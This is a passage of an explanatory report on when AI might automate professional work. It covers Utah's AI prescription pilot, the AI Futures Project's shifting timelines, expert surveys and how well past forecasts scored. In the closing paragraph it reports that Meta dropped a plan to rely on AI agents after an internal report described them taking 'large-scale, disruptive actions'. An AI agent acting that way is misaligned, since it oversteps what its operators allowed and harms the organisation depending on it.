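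But Utah can't waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's system falls under its authority. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the agency's permission. A pilot can last at most three years, including extensions, so a permanent change would need new rules or legislation.

Insurers may be harder to satisfy than regulators. If one renewal in 10,000 leads to a $200,000 claim, claims add $20 to the cost of every renewal. At one in a million, they add 20 cents. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, an insurer would need to see about 30,000 renewals without a claim (0.9999^30,000 is about 5%), which a pilot with a few hundred patients can't provide.

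There is also historical evidence for a delay of decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how the first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings and production around electric motors. Banks and hospitals may likewise have to reorganise their work before they see large gains from AI. But software needs no new buildings, and a company can give a new model to all its staff in a day, so the comparison probably overstates the delay.

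There are also signs that the rules can change quickly. Utah created its AI office in 2024. Doctronic's pilot began less than two years later, and the state authorised first prescriptions for acne about nine months after that. The medical board, which had asked for the suspension, now has a working group that reviews new proposals, and the state has asked it to help evaluate about 40 more. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

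Many office jobs don't require a licence. Of the occupations in Suleyman's February forecast, lawyers need a licence to practise and accountants need one for some of their work, but anyone can manage a project or write an advertisement without one. For unlicensed jobs, the delay depends mainly on how soon employers trust AI's output and reorganise work around it.

A law requiring a professional's signature may not protect many professionals' jobs. A doctor who takes two minutes to check a prescription renewal can approve 30 an hour, or 300 if only one in ten has to be checked. Clinics could then need far fewer doctors for this work, even if the law still required a licensed doctor for every prescription. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, hopes AI will eventually let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can now.

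The length of the delay will probably depend on how quickly evidence about a particular decision accumulates. A service that renewed 1,000 prescriptions a day would renew about 30,000 in a month, though some side effects would take longer to appear. A five-year business loan takes years to prove good or bad, however many loans the bank makes. Large mergers are rare and slow to judge, so AI could advise on them for decades before there were enough results to show that it could safely make the decisions itself.

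## What forecasters and commentators expect, and how their dates have moved

Many of the best-known AI forecasts give dates for AI that can do all the programming or research at an AI company, rather than the work of lawyers or loan officers. The forecasters expect other professions to follow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the most detailed forecasts of this kind. In November 2026 its members gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for roughly the same milestone was December 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2035.

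### The AI 2027 scenario

The group became widely known in April 2025 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, summarised the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

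The title refers to the year the authors thought most likely, which differs from their median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is late 2029, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

Several newspapers missed this distinction when the group published new forecasts around the start of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that they compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the delay look about a year longer than it was. The same post lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all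 cognitive tasks:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | About 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
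| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The earliest entries are rough. For example, the group inferred the 2070 date from Kokotajlo's past estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The April 2026 dates come from the group's statement that both medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

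### Why the dates moved later, then sooner

In 2022, Lifland moved his median ten years earlier because he had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In 2025, he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates later. Kokotajlo did so in February, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had persuaded him to allow more time for the gaps between high benchmark scores and real programming work. He added that the slowdown in pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions too.

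He moved again in August after talking to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, with time horizons of perhaps eight hours by August, but METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Developers had scaled up training a great deal, and progress had sped up somewhat, without a very large jump. Lifland's reasons that summer were corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down ("downlift").

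In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reversed part of the delay. They focused on an "automated coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

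- They switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks, on which time horizons had grown faster.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo decided that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, instead of three years, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

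A simple calculation shows roughly how much the last two changes matter. Suppose the best model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching the same success rate on three-year tasks takes 12.6 doublings of task length, which is 69 months at 5.5 months each. Doublings of four months each cut the wait by 19 months, to 50, and lowering the target to one-year tasks cuts it by another six, to 44. The group's actual model allows growth to speed up, so it gives earlier dates. The lower target would bring the date forward in either version, but it reflects a judgement about what task length is enough rather than measured progress.

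### How the group forecasts automated coding

By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Their new preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

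months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the amount above 1 would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

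The current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027. The staff surveys also imply a doubling time of only about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had arrived ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose an even longer doubling time.

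In the group's full model, AI automates coding and then research, which speeds up improvements in AI software, and the better software automates more research. The group also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, because a company could automate all its coding and still depend on people to decide what to try.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead found the model overconfident. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to account for influences it leaves out.

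### The step from coding to other professions

None of these calculations uses data on law, medicine or lending. The group forecasts that AI will automate coding first, then AI research. It expects the faster research to lead to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), its current definition of AGI. This is similar to Forethought's route, in which AI improves itself first and learns the professions afterwards.

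In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about a year after his median for an automated coder, while Lifland's was about three years after. For professional work, this gap matters as much as the date for coding, and there is much less evidence about it. Lifland thinks the model overestimates the gap because it leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Halstead tried to correct for that by capping the gap in many of his simulations, in some cases at as little as two years. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case research involves delays the model doesn't include.

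Lifland acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, which Dwarkesh Patel and Tom Reed would probably dispute. He guesses that modelling data separately would delay the dates "a bit", at least where synthetic data is a poor substitute for real data. A small delay seems reasonable for coding, where developers can easily generate and check examples. The delay could be much longer for lending, where outcomes take years, unless AI research produces a system that can learn from very few examples.

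Since August the group has also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it down. Before then, the authors hadn't made clear whether their dates allowed for such a slowdown, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. This clarification could account for part of any change between the older and newer dates.

### The November 2026 revision

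Less than three months after the August update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and the group calculated that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November.

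The revision concentrates on a "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They tried several methods, including these:

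| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend figures from Anthropic on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method uses the group's existing model, which runs many simulations with different assumptions. It keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate and takes their median. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because progress was accelerating less sharply in the remaining simulations.

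The February date therefore depends heavily on METR's estimate, which had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, the same as the group's figure for May, and there would be much less reason to move the dates. If the true figure were 3, even February 2027 might be too late.

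The authors published quickly because they considered the topic urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also couldn't establish why their earlier model had been wrong. That matters more for TED-AI than for the research milestone, because a forecast for all white-collar work extrapolates further beyond what anyone has observed. The authors agree about automated research in 2027, but their probabilities for what follows it before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

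### Other forecasters who moved

Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In October the writer Benjamin Todd also decided he had been too cautious. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his March 2025 article, which had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He had extended existing trends to the end of 2026, but AI had improved faster than he had projected.

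*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an article from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, was more sceptical. It predicted that Anthropic's forecast would be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It still predicted very impressive systems by early 2027, which would perhaps double the speed of research engineering at leading companies and would succeed more often than not on tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

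METR's assessment suggests that AI's effect on research has already exceeded that expectation. Doubling the speed of engineering doesn't double the speed of research, because researchers also have to design experiments and wait for computers to run them. If engineering takes up half of a project, doubling its speed shortens the project by a quarter, which speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.33. METR's estimate implies that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's forecast could still be wrong, because AI that greatly accelerates research may be unable to do most other work at an expert's level.

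### What larger groups expect

Larger and more varied groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In a survey from April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

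Even a forecast of 2028 may be too late. Ramez Naam's comparison of METR-style time horizons with OpenAI's internal data implies that leading models could already manage tasks of about 6.6 hours at 80% success. That figure is an extrapolation, 33 times the horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's own work. At the rate of growth METR currently measures, the 6.6-hour horizon would pass eight hours in about a month, while the 12-minute horizon would need more than five doublings to reach that length.

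The same panel expected AGI much later, with a median date of 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be scored. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts therefore expected about 20 years to pass between AI reliably completing day-long software tasks and AI doing expert-level work across most fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use an even more demanding definition of AGI, expected only a few years between automated coding and AGI.

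In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), about 15% of those invited (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

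The combined answers gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. These dates should be close together, because a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 69-year gap comes largely from how people respond to the two questions. Perhaps "every task" makes them think of separate pieces of work, while "every occupation" makes them think of whole jobs like a surgeon's or a judge's. Quoting only the first date makes the same researchers sound far more optimistic than quoting only the second.

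Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year when the chance will reach 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. The second form tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends giving a range instead of a single median. For the tasks and occupations questions combined, respondents gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

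These researchers had also shortened their timelines over the previous year. Their medians had been 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, 13 and 48 years later than the new dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the method behind all four surveys, including the latest, from 2024. All four came before any model had a time horizon of an hour on METR's original tasks, so they don't show how researchers have responded to the progress of 2025 and 2026.

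| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier date | Later revision or latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 (January 2026) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Medians of December 2030 and January 2035 (January 2026) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) |
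| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 (November 2026) |
| LEAP panel | AGI | | 2050 (spring 2026) |
| AI Impacts survey | Every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Most professional tasks | Fully automated by February to August 2027 (February 2026) | Better than people, 2027 to 2028 (December 2026) |

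### How far the moves are independent

Many of these forecasters know each other, read the same METR reports and adopt each other's estimates, so their moves to 2027 or 2028 are not fully independent evidence. Lifland thinks his move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's two moves in 2025 followed Lifland and Jurkovic's argument and a conversation with Greenblatt. In August 2026 Kokotajlo used a private estimate by Greenblatt in judging current uplift, and chose a longer doubling time partly because he deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland.

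Other forecasters also describe their dates relative to the group's. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first said their dates were closer to Kokotajlo's for some milestones and to Lifland's for others. After looking at their numbers more carefully, they decided they were close to Lifland on both coding and TED-AI, and said their views weren't very stable. Counting all three as separate forecasts would count much of the same reasoning more than once.

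A little statistics shows how much this can matter. If n forecasters are equally accurate and any two of their errors have a correlation of r, then averaging their forecasts is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 2.3. These correlations are only examples, because nobody has measured the correlation among people who forecast AI.

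The problem can also arise within one person's forecast. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, which made him somewhat more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without first working out the dates they implied. But each method required someone to decide what level of horizon, uplift or revenue would amount to an automated coder, and a person who already expects one in 2028 may choose levels that produce that date. The August update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased in this way, and that Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

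Shared evidence can still be good evidence. If METR's measurements are sound, forecasters ought to respond to them together, and they have moved their dates both earlier and later. Some moved their dates later after progress in mid-2025 disappointed them, which would have been unlikely if the group only reinforced its members' enthusiasm. However, the November revision is weaker support for a short timeline than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because all the authors relied heavily on one assessment of one company.

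A change of mind is more informative when it comes from someone who reads the evidence differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect similar benchmark scores and still have very different timelines, because they disagree about what the scores mean. It contrasts Lifland with Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI. Someone with long timelines who has always thought benchmarks a poor guide to real work has little reason to change their mind after another high score. They might change it if a bank let AI run part of its lending for a year and the AI lost no more money than the bank's loan officers.

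The AI Impacts surveys cover thousands of researchers, who are therefore probably more independent of each other than the AI Futures Project's forecasters are. But many of these researchers may not have thought hard about forecasting, and the effect of how questions are worded suggests that some of their answers are improvised. The AI Futures Project's views are carefully developed, but they come from a handful of people who influence each other.

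### Which forecasts are about professional work

The dates for an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher are about work inside AI companies. They matter for lawyers and bankers only if the later step to other professions is short. TED-AI, the AI Impacts question about occupations, and the forecasts by Suleyman, Sholto Douglas and Ezekiel Emanuel cover professional work directly. So does Kokotajlo's November 2023 forecast, which gave a median of 2027 for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. His AGI median later moved to the end of 2030 before it came forward again.

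Some forecasters predict "AGI" without saying what it would mean for any job. Lee notes that Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. If AI could write every credit memo by the end of 2027 but banks still needed officers to negotiate loans, readers could disagree about whether Benaich was right.

Even a precise definition of AGI may not fit an employer's needs. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts, but a bank might gladly use a system that was only as good as its average loan officer, and that could happen years before AGI. The definition also allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. If a loan officer costs $60 an hour, a system that did the same work for $300 could still qualify, but the bank would have no reason to buy it.

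Even the TED-AI forecast is about ability. The AI Futures Project's figures of 35% to 65% don't cover how long banks would take to let such a system approve loans.

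## How accurate earlier forecasts were, and why the range stays wide

Over the past few years, most forecasters expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did. They predicted AI's effects on jobs and the economy more accurately, and a forecast about professional work depends on both kinds of prediction.

### Todd's scoring

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

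Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming contests. The time horizon is METR's measure, taken at an 80% success rate.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
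| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
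| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panellist missed by more than he did. The time horizon forecasts were out of date almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed on 11 May 2026, produced median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year, but METR had already put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May.

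The largest error was in mathematics. The 2054 date is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts answered an easier question, which also counted AI that gave substantial help with one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert still gave only a 60% chance by 2040. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

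Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores too literally. When the underlying ability improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a score rise by two points and expects another two points next year will forecast much too low. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has forecast more accurately since.

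He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment. But AI can affect particular workers without much change in national totals. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19% in the fields AI affects.

### Whether everyone was too slow

In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave low probabilities to AI progress that then happened, which supports Todd's view of them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts predict AI progress, climate technology and various threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI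 actually made on four tests, and AI experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So forecasters don't underestimate every new technology. The difference may be that one model in one laboratory can set a benchmark record, whereas capturing carbon at scale requires funding and building plants. Automating a profession requires both a capable model and many employers to install it.

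The forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed don't fit Todd's claim about "almost everyone". Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted scores on five benchmarks. Their median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (forecast 62%, result 82%), and too high on the software test SWE-bench Verified (88% and 80.9%). Fifteen forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overshot by much more, with a median of 66%.

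Survey results depend heavily on who takes part. The organisers of the 2025 survey recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter, and half of their forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. LEAP's panel is more varied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the selection of participants among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with question framing and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number seen.

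Even these enthusiasts greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. Anchoring explains a little of the error, because the survey showed them a figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. But even tripling the correct starting figure, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third of the 421, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

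Detailed scenarios of very fast progress have also run a little ahead of events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75% by July as more data arrived. Revenue again exceeded the forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as undecided.

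All these scores depend on which questions the organisers chose. Organisers like benchmarks because they give a definite number by a set date. Nobody runs a tournament on whether AI gives sound advice about mergers, because there is no agreed way to settle the answer. Faster improvement in models also raises benchmark scores in mathematics, coding and computer use together, so a forecaster who missed on all three may have made only one mistake.

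Forecasters can be too sure as well as too early or too late. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Many of the questions asked for a range that the reader thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. On a question about how AI would rank against people in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them (Carlini, 2025). At least half of these readers were therefore bound to be wrong, though each had allowed only a 10% chance of it. Carlini saw the same overconfidence across the survey, both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought language models would never be useful. Forecasters can correct for this overconfidence by widening their ranges, rather than by moving their dates earlier.

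### Stretching a company leader's deadline

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher on prominent people than Todd is. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
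- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was the gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. Five predictions are too few to give a reliable rate, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than average. It also marks a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The annual State of AI Report, which has a longer record, graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

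Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months actually took six to 18, or one to three times as long. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman said that AI would fully automate most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. If it takes three times as long, it will happen between February 2029 and August 2030. Todd's rule therefore gives a range of February 2027 to August 2030.

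This is only a rough guide. Todd's rule turns six months into six to 18, which could mean either multiplying a forecast by one to three or adding up to a year. Adding up to a year to Suleyman's forecast gives a range that ends in August 2028, two years sooner than multiplying does. AI 2027's record suggests an even narrower range. At 75% of the predicted pace, 12 to 18 months become 16 to 24, which is June 2027 to February 2028.

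A leader who says what a model will do in six months may have already seen an early version of it. But Suleyman also predicted that work would be "fully automated", which depends on hospitals, law firms and banks as well as developers. The closest precedent is Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, because it concerned a whole profession. He gave it five years. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Ars Technica reported in August 2026 that AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. More than twice the forecast time has already passed, and nobody knows what the final multiple will be. Any rule that multiplies forecast times also assumes that the predicted event eventually happens.

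### What moves the date

Most of the disagreement about dates comes from how forecasters define the milestone and what they assume about the shape of the trend, transfer beyond software, access to data, and permission to use the system. A hypothetical forecast shows how much each of these can matter. In December 2026, a forecaster predicts that AI will make lending decisions as well as an average loan officer by December 2028. They reason that this would take a time horizon 100 times longer than today's. That is 6.6 doublings, or 24 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling.

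Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, argues that when a forecaster's median is only a few years away, defining the milestone differently can easily double or triple the time to reach it. Doubling the 24-month median would move the forecast to December 2030, and tripling it would move the forecast to December 2032.

Cotra defines her own milestones by what would happen to an industry if all the people left. At "adequacy", AI could keep some output going, however badly. At "parity", losing the people would do less damage than losing the AI. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. A bank whose software could approve a few simple loans unaided would have reached adequacy in lending. It would reach supremacy only when its loan officers made its lending worse, as a human partner now makes a chess computer play worse. Someone who says "AI will automate lending" could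 mean any of the three milestones.

Forecasters can give very different answers to questions that sound alike. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares several forecasts from the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much as that would.

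LEAP's much-quoted median of 2050 for AGI is also conditional. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and 2050 is their median date if that happens. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance by 2050. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall median would be around 2057 if the probability grows evenly between 2050 and 2065. Questions about what other people will conclude can also confuse readers. Comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute revised its report after an error over a question of this type.

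The shape of the trend matters about as much as the definition. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the same hundredfold increase would take almost four years, until late 2030. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, it would take about 18 months, until June 2028. The doubling times, starting at 3.6 months, would then add up to only 36 months, so the time horizon would become infinite within three years. Small differences in assumed acceleration therefore lead to very different dates. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, people disagree strongly about how far the trend will curve upwards.

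Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index of capability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This could have been a single change of pace or the start of a continuing acceleration, and past data can't show which. Even collaborators' forecasts can differ widely. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on AI 2027's timelines, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected.

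A trend measured on software may also overstate how good models are at lending. A similar gap exists even within software. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about eight when the projects' maintainers judged the work instead of an automatic grader. That is a factor of about six, or 2.6 doublings. If the invented forecaster had overlooked a gap of the same size in lending, the date would be nine or ten months later, in the autumn of 2029.

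Access to data, by contrast, may cause no delay or a very long one. If a model can learn to lend from banks' old files and a few thousand invented cases, the December 2028 date stands. If it also needs loan results for the kind of applicant banks now refuse, a five-year loan made today won't provide them in full until December 2031. Averaging the two cases gives a date in 2030 that neither supports. Cotra made a similar point in a 2020 report, part of which Hadshar quotes. Her model estimated when developers could afford enough computing for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. She expected it to overstate the probability of such AI in the next few years, because datasets, testing or regulation could cause delays even once the computing was affordable.

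Needing permission can delay a bank's use of the system without changing when the system becomes able to do the work. If the bank's regulator required a two-year trial that could begin only once the model was ready, AI would start approving loans in December 2030. An unregulated company still has to be willing to use the system. According to an internal report described by AI Forecast Ledger, Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and rely on AI agents, then abandoned the plan. The report mentions agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". Meta needed nobody's approval, and it has far more AI expertise than any bank.

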